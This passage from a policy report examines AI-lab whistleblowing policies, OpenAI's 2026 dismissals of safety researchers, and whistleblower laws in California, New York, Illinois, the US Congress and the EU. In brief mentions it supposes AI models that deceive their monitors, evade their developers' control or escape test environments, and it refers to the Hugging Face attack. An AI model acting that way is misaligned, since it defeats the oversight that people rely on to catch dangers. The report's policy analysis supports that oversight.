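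AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. It praised OpenAI for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But the policy lists those promises under misconduct, and it promises people who anonymously report a safety concern only a message when the review is over.

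AIWI also found no right of appeal and no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. It couldn't establish that staff can enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, beyond what the law already requires. It therefore advises people to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious, even internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that the whistleblower had reported internally in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases against companies under federal law. If most people report internally first, they will make up most of the cases even if reporting externally is riskier, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

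Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training. This changed a rule rather than breaking one, so an employee who objected would have had no breach to report. Anthropic may protect such employees anyway. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it answered that its whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns when no specific rule had been broken, but it has not published that part of the policy.

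Google DeepMind gave the same answer about its own policies, but they are also internal. The public can read only Google's general code of conduct, which prohibits retaliation. Meta has published parts of its rules and is writing a separate process for reporting AI risks. xAI has published nothing, and told the institute that it protects outside disclosures only when they go to a regulator.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores these policies on 29 features, each out of ten. The table gives the scores most relevant to the difference between a report and a leak.

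| Feature of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Easy for those people to find and read | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
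| Confidentiality contracts cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal against the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall, all 29 features | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The differences among the top three overall scores are too small to mean much. For example, the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. Google's high scores rely heavily on its own survey answers about policies that nobody outside the company can check. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all chose the answer that they broadly protect disclosures to outsiders, and the question gave accredited journalists as an example. But OpenAI's note to its answer mentioned only government agencies, and the institute later gave Anthropic's published policy no points for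 protecting disclosures to the media.

A good policy may also do little for staff if the company ignores it. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. None of the companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy.

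### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Kokotajlo and the others who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 wanted more than a reporting line. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not use agreements to stop people from criticising it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
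3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, regular question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The hotline covered part of the second principle, but the question sessions and office hours were not anonymous.

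OpenAI and Anthropic have largely adopted the principle that staff should be able to criticize the company without losing vested money, except for the mutual non-disparagement agreements that some departing staff sign. Google told the Future of Life Institute that some of its agreements limit what staff can disclose publicly but leave them free to go to regulators.

Companies have partly met the letter's request for anonymous reporting. OpenAI's reporting line goes to Compliance, which decides whether to take a concern further, while the letter also asked for a route to an independent organisation. Companies have done even less to make anonymity verifiable. The institute gave all nine companies in its index zero for independent certification of their reporting systems.

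Open criticism is harder to measure because it depends on what managers tolerate. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly discussed the chance of human extinction while working at Anthropic. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the July 2026 petition for tools to slow automated AI development. That would have been surprising at any large company a few years ago. But these people were expressing opinions, and open criticism is harder to allow when a critic needs internal facts to make the case.

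Companies have made the least progress on the fourth principle. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still prohibits except where the law protects the disclosure. Of the three leading companies, only Google got full marks for protecting disclosure to the media. The companies' reluctance is understandable, because the principle would let an employee decide that internal processes had failed and then publish something the company could never make secret again.

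### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

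Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) relays a CNBC report that all three had called for slower development or raised safety concerns on X in September. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, which mostly means that people can still check a model's conduct by reading its written reasoning. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition adopted.

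They published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October, along with posts describing the reasons OpenAI gave each of them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out, as Forlini reported. The reason given was how he had communicated with METR, but nobody told him which message was at fault or put anything in writing.

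Balesni was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak and colleagues wrote in the letter that he had discussed his work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

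OpenAI said it dismissed Wang for accessing an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

The letter also denied two rumours. The first was that the three had leaked information for an article The Information published on 1 September, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make models harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their own attempts to get companies to limit such techniques. The second was that they had shared a board-level memo, an allegation they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

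OpenAI replied most fully in an internal memo, which it later gave to reporters. In it, an unnamed research leader praised the researchers' work, supported their recommendations and denied retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that on 9 October OpenAI publicly accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken and how OpenAI protects people who raise concerns, the company did not answer directly.

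Much of the dispute is about whether the rules existed. OpenAI referred to "established company procedures", while the letter said policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". Both could be right, because OpenAI certainly had general rules on confidential information but may not have decided how they applied to an investigation unlike any it had allowed before. Korbak might then have broken a rule as OpenAI later interpreted it, while doing what everyone around him considered normal.

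OpenAI has given no public evidence for its accusation. It has some good reasons not to, since details could expose the information it wants to protect or harm the researchers' reputations. Neither reason explains why it would not give Korbak a written account of his own conduct. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they chose which details to include, and they have not published their messages to outsiders either.

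The letter warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Wang wrote that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". No survey has tested whether OpenAI's staff are afraid to speak. Such fear is plausible even if OpenAI acted fairly, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they aren't doing it too.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify cutting off METR. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and after the letter OpenAI repeated that it was committed to bringing them in. The White House's deadline for hiring external auditors should also make it harder for OpenAI to end outside review altogether, though the company could choose someone other than METR. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. As of 11 October,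 Bot Mutiny had found no outside review of either side's account.

### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. It accused both of leaking, but The Decoder reported that nobody outside the company knew what they had supposedly leaked.

That June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had later sent it to members of the board. He says the HR department gave him a formal warning for this and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered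 sensitive. He says OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI said his security concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and it disagreed with many of his claims. If he quoted the company correctly, he would have lost his job partly for using an internal channel, which would be stronger evidence of retaliation than anything yet public about the 2026 dismissals. But the only public account of what OpenAI told him is his own. He also admits sending the other document outside the company, so OpenAI had a possible reason to dismiss him that did not involve the memo.

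OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in a case that didn't involve a leak. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode", which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence, and its stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false", she said, as quoted by Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*.

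The order of events is weak evidence of retaliation, though it may look suspicious. A vice president of product policy probably objects to many plans, so almost any dismissal would come soon after some objection. A company also has to take a discrimination complaint seriously whoever it concerns. But an outsider can't tell a sound complaint from a convenient one.

Google had a similar dispute in February 2021, when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead its research on AI ethics. It accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated her colleague Timnit Gebru, whose departure two months earlier was also disputed. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic between its summer 2025 index and June 2026. This may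 be because Anthropic treated its critics better or because its disputes stayed private.

### Why both sides have a case

Companies have a strong security reason to punish leaks, as well as a commercial one. If someone stole a model or the method for training it, a less careful company or a hostile government could use it without any of the original safeguards. Aschenbrenner's own memo was about this danger. A company can't simply exempt safety researchers from its security rules, because they know as much as anybody about its most dangerous models. It also can't let each researcher decide what is sensitive, because a researcher may remove every detail that looks important and still leave one that a competitor could combine with what it already knows.

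But outside review is impossible if nobody shares confidential information. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, needed OpenAI's internal records and somebody to explain them. If Korbak had had to clear every answer with a lawyer, the investigation would have been slower, and the company under investigation would have controlled what the investigators learned.

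Unclear rules about leaks discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Suppose a researcher wants to tell an evaluator about a worrying test result, but thinks there is a 5% chance the company will call this a leak and dismiss her. If she has $3 million in unvested shares, sending the message has an expected cost of $150,000, and she gains nothing personally. She will probably stay quiet, even if the company would have been happy for her to speak. Vague rules are likely to silence the most careful people first, and they will do little to deter someone who intends to leak.

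Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. For each investigation, OpenAI could name the outsiders it has cleared, list the kinds of information they may receive, and appoint someone to answer questions quickly and in writing. Staff who followed the rules would be protected, and OpenAI would find it much easier to justify dismissing someone who ignored them.

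### What would show whether a dismissal was retaliation?

An employee who broke a rule may still have suffered retaliation. If many people break the same rule and the company dismisses only its critics, the violation is probably not the reason. The most useful fact is therefore how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing. If, for example, 12 employees had given METR similar details and OpenAI had dismissed only the two who had publicly called for slower development, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it had dismissed everyone who shared such details, whatever their opinions.

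The July petition gives OpenAI some support here. 394 of its employees had signed and it dismissed three people, so signing alone was not enough to lose someone a job. Signing may still have made OpenAI look harder for a violation, so it also matters when the investigation began, who ordered it and what prompted it. An investigation prompted by a routine security alert would look very different from one prompted by an executive's complaint about a post on X.

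Other facts would settle particular claims. OpenAI's rules in force during the Hugging Face investigation would show whether Korbak had clear instructions. Balesni's messages to his managers would show whether they knew what he was sharing and approved it. IT records should contain the dates of Wang's requests, and email logs should show how many of the executive's messages she opened. For Beiermeister, an investigator would need the date of the discrimination complaint and the evidence for it. The investigator would also need to know who decided to dismiss her and whether they had disagreed with her about adult mode.

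OpenAI holds most of this evidence, though METR presumably has its own copies of what Korbak sent. A confidentiality agreement may prevent METR from releasing them. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the letter addressed, could ask an outside law firm to examine the files and publish a summary that leaves out the secrets. Otherwise the facts will probably come out only if one of the researchers sues and a court orders OpenAI to hand over its records.

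## What do whistleblower laws protect?

A researcher who sues over her dismissal has to show that a law protected what she said and her choice of whom to tell. This is often difficult for someone warning about AI in the United States. Sayidali and colleagues point out that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as cheating shareholders, and most state laws cover only reports that someone has broken the law.

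Much of what worries AI researchers is legal. No federal law sets how reliably a company must be able to monitor a model before using it. A researcher who finds that a new model sometimes deceives its monitor may therefore have no offence to name, even if the problem is far more dangerous than forged invoices, which an accountant could report as a crime.

Congress has closed similar gaps one industry at a time. It passed whistleblower laws for nuclear energy in 1978 and later for the airlines, among other industries, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. David Robinson wanted OpenAI to learn from the nuclear and airline industries.

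### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and helps whistleblowers partly by making more conduct illegal. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report certain serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An older California law already protects any employee who tells a manager or a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, so it now covers an employee of one of these companies who reports that the company is ignoring its own framework.

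AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But each company writes its own framework, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken the law. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

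- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company cannot use a contract to stop her.

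Large developers must also give covered employees an internal way to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, which is more than OpenAI promises in its published policy to someone who raises a safety concern anonymously. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, points out that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her worry was sincere but poorly founded and the company worked out who she was, she might have no claim.

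The remedies are stronger than the definitions. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This burden on the company would help an employee whose case is as unclear as those of the employees OpenAI dismissed. A judge can also order temporary relief, which could include giving her back her job, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Temporary relief matters in AI because a researcher who waits two years for a verdict will have missed several generations of models.

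### What the law left out

Amendments weakened SB 53 shortly before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and another cut the maximum fine for breaking the law's other rules from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Tech Policy Press also criticised the law in its headline, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, though the article described useful features such as the monthly updates.

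Any employee can now report that a company has broken its own framework, so "illusion" seems too strong. But the loss of protection for contractors is serious. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety, so some of the people who test a model for dangers cannot safely report what they find. Staff of outside evaluators have no protection either.

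Employees may not know whether the law covers them. LawAI thinks it probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit coverage to part of a safety team. Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, would very likely have qualified. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might well not have. An argument for the narrow definition is that safety staff will make better-informed reports, but a network engineer may be the first to notice a hole in a test environment.

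California's harm threshold is also unusually high. The danger must be to more than 50 people, while LawAI says New York's general law covers significant harm to one person. Deaths in separate incidents may not be counted together in California, and an attack that a human tells the model to carry out does not count, however large.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company that barely qualifies as a large developer takes in that much revenue in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, so the fine is probably the least important deterrent.

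Nobody outside the government can yet tell how well this works, because employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law and the attorney general will start publishing anonymised summaries only from 1 January 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials ways to check their claims. Employees' reports are important for checking those claims because most of the other information officials receive comes from the companies.

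A protected report also needs someone to act on it. LawAI warned early in 2026 that the attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene unless someone had broken the law, and that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, so at least one federal body can choose to act on a danger.

### New York and Illinois

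New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The RAISE Act seems to add no special protection for AI whistleblowers, but New York needed it less because its general labour law already protects workers in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity causing it is legal. That law also covers former employees and many individual contractors.

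New York usually expects workers to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger. In California an employee can go straight to the attorney general.

In mid-2026, Illinois enacted a law modelled on the other two, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking and name New York as the exception, but Illinois' general whistleblower law has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers since 2025. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee in New York may therefore have broader protection than a colleague doing the same job at the San Francisco headquarters. LawAI has also cited proposals in other states, including a Colorado bill to protect reports of a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not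 out of compliance with any law".

### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

Existing federal law can still help AI employees when their concern involves investors. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to rewards for reporting violations and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

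An SEC rule prohibits anyone from obstructing a person who wants to report a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. The whistleblowers did not have to prove that any model was dangerous, because the contracts would break the rule if they contained the terms alleged in the complaint.

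OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that year about the allegedly illegal agreements, according to his office. The SEC does not seem to have announced any penalty. But the complaint and the scandal over exit papers helped Grassley argue for a law written for AI companies.

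When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its staff also gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that its testing was secure and an employee had good reason to think this was false, she could report it as possible fraud. She would have no such claim if Anthropic had described the danger honestly.

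That act's history also shows how much definitions matter. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In many of them, the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

### The main federal bill

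Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
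- a security lapse that could let someone steal the most advanced AI.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because a whistleblower would not have to identify a law that was broken.

The words "substantial and specific" come from the law for government employees. In a 2010 case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe. But the danger must be specific, so Coxon's general warning that companies were racing toward superintelligence would probably not qualify. A report that a particular model could get past a particular security barrier would be much more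 likely to qualify.

Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employee might have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence. This is a good reason to remove the phrase, though the problem may be smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation. She could therefore be protected even if she is wrong about the company's response.

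Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration.

The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes shares, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 and another $1.2 million a year in vesting shares, and wins her case 18 months after her dismissal. She has lost $2.25 million. Twice her lost pay would be $900,000 if only salary counts, or $4.5 million if shares count too. A company might risk the smaller payment to get rid of a critic, although she could still seek the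 value of her shares as compensation.

Gitau and colleagues also want quick court orders like California's, fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and protection against threats to a whistleblower's immigration status. They would extend protection to staff of outside evaluators, who might discover, for example, that a company had reported only its favourable test results.

### Where the federal proposals stand

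S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee and was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It had not moved despite a letter of support from 22 groups, which the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

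In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But senators offer far more amendments than they vote on. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate could take it up later or never. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups were still lobbying over the bill on 2 November. By early December Congress had not passed a final version, so the amendment was not law.

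The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower terms. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that it met best practice "to an extent", but considered Grassley's bill stronger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its wording, such a law could suspend SB 53's protection for reports of danger before Congress replaced it.

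The newest bills avoid that problem. On 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced what became the SAFE AI Act. By 4 December there was a discussion draft of that act, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three would override stronger state laws. Their summary doesn't mention whistleblower terms.

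These bills could help whistleblowers anyway, because each would create a regulator that understands AI, and SAFE and MONITOR would turn some dangers into breaches of law. Under SAFE, for example, models would have to meet government safety standards, so an employee could report a model that failed them. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. With such a rule, an employee who found a hole in a test environment might no longer have to prove how dangerous it was.

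### Europe's wider protection

METR (2026) lists the European Union's AI Act alongside the California, New York and Illinois laws that bind frontier developers. The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not cover such relatives, although couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

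Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a worker can report internally or go directly to the authorities. If her employer then punishes her, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive generally protects reports of breaches of EU law, not of every danger, though a breach can include technically legal conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, which oversees the most capable general models. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. The tool opened about eight months before the EU's whistleblower directive began to cover the Act, so its first users had to rely mostly on anonymity for protection. An employee in California can also use the tool, but EU law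 probably would not protect her from being fired there.

### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer finds that a model under test could reach computers outside the company. Her manager plans to fix the problem after the launch. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but she tells a regulator, and the company dismisses her.

If she works in San Francisco, her best argument is that the company has broken its own safety framework. If the framework promises to isolate models during testing, California law protects her whatever her job is, and she may report the breach to any government agency. Her argument would be much weaker if the framework only promised "appropriate" security.

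She could instead report a catastrophic risk, but only if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to think that a single incident could do more than $1 billion of damage or seriously harm more than 50 people. A model that could attack many hospitals might meet that test, but one that could reach only a single harmless server would not.

She would be safer reporting a danger to the attorney general than to California's Office of Emergency Services. Companies report critical incidents to that office, but SB 53 does not name it among the recipients for reports of danger.

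New York law would probably protect her, since she told her manager first and only has to show that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That would be easier to show if the model could interfere with a power grid than if it could only copy files. The result in Illinois would probably be similar.

Existing federal law offers her much less. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar employee, who warned the government before the Hugging Face attack, and conclude that that employee's protection would be unclear. If her company sells to the government, she might use a law for employees of federal contractors that covers reports of dangers to public health or safety. S. 1792 would help her more, because she could argue that leaving the fix until after the launch was not an appropriate response, and the bill would also cover dangers to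 national security.

In Dublin, a court might find that the company had broken no rule. The AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, although developers of the riskiest models must assess dangers that arise during development. But she would probably keep her protection, because the directive also protects someone who had reasonable grounds to think her report was within its scope.

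The table shows how her position changes if she tells a journalist or a non-governmental evaluator such as METR, without the company's permission.

| Law | Regulator | Journalist | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, breach of law | Yes | No | No |
| California, danger only | Unclear | No | No |
| New York | Probably | No | No |
| Illinois | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Existing federal law | Mostly no | No | No |
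| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | Probably | No | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Probably | Sometimes | Probably not |

Only the EU law gives her a real chance of protection if she goes to a journalist. She could qualify if she had reasonable grounds to think that the public was in imminent or obvious danger, or that going to the authorities would bring retaliation or had little chance of working. She could also qualify if she had reported to the authorities and they had not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. At the current pace of AI development, a company could release the model long before then.

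These laws mostly protect reports to people with official power, which METR lacks, even though it would probably understand her finding better than a lawyer in the attorney general's office. Illinois is a possible exception, because its law covers some disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government evaluator, is part of the Commerce Department, so it is probably a "federal authority" under California's law. A researcher whose company dismissed him for talking to METR, as Korbak says OpenAI did, would probably have to show that another, protected report had contributed to the dismissal.

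### Should the protection be broader?

Broader protection would produce more false alarms. AI risks are new and hard to measure, and a researcher who sees one part of a system may not know that another part makes it safe. An employee who expects to lose her job could also make a report to get legal protection. In California, the company would then need clear and convincing evidence to defend a dismissal it had already planned.

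The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on who hears it. Suppose only one report in 20 is right, and an investigation costs a regulator $50,000. Finding one real danger would cost $1 million, which is cheap if the danger could do $1 billion of damage. A regulator can also keep false reports confidential, whereas publishing one in a newspaper could ruin a safe product or cause panic. This is a good reason to protect reports to regulators broadly and reports to journalists only in exceptional cases, which is roughly what the EU does.

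Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a useful report may have to describe an unreleased model in detail. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly cover dangers that break no law, so Congress should extend it to such dangers if it passes S. 1792. California law requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on to other parts of government.

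Evaluators are a harder case, because a private organisation has no official duty to keep the company's secrets. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting evaluators' staff who already have access to a model under a written agreement. These staff could then report what they see, without every company employee gaining a right to send them documents.

National security is the best reason to limit whistleblower protections. A detailed account of how to make a model escape its test environment could help an attacker, and an official who received it might handle it carelessly. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an engineer who thinks a legal military use of her company's model is dangerous could not rely on the law's protection for reports of danger. The EU directive leaves national security to member states.

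But secrecy can also hide the weaknesses that foreign spies would exploit. S. 1792 addresses this by protecting people who report that an advanced model could be stolen, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in a memo to OpenAI's board. It protects only lawful disclosures, so it would not excuse someone who gave classified documents to a person without clearance. An engineer worried about a classified project would need to find an official with the right clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand her, and the bill does not guarantee that she could.

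## Should a researcher who fears the harm stay or leave?

A law can protect a researcher who warns a regulator, but she still has to decide whether she should keep working for the company. According to Benton, many safety researchers believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, but that they may be taking part in enormous harm if they stay.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

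The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of such choices. A member of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or speak up to try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that leads members to put off leaving and try voice first. Managers listen more to people who might leave, so voice tends to work best when leaving is possible but not too easy.

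Exit can also weaken voice. The members who care most about quality are usually the best at complaining and likely to leave first. In one of Hirschman's examples, the most concerned parents move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and the state school loses the people who would have pressed it to improve. Similarly, if five members of a 20-person safety team strongly object to a rushed launch and all resign over it, there may be nobody to object to the next one. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when, by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks left within several months.

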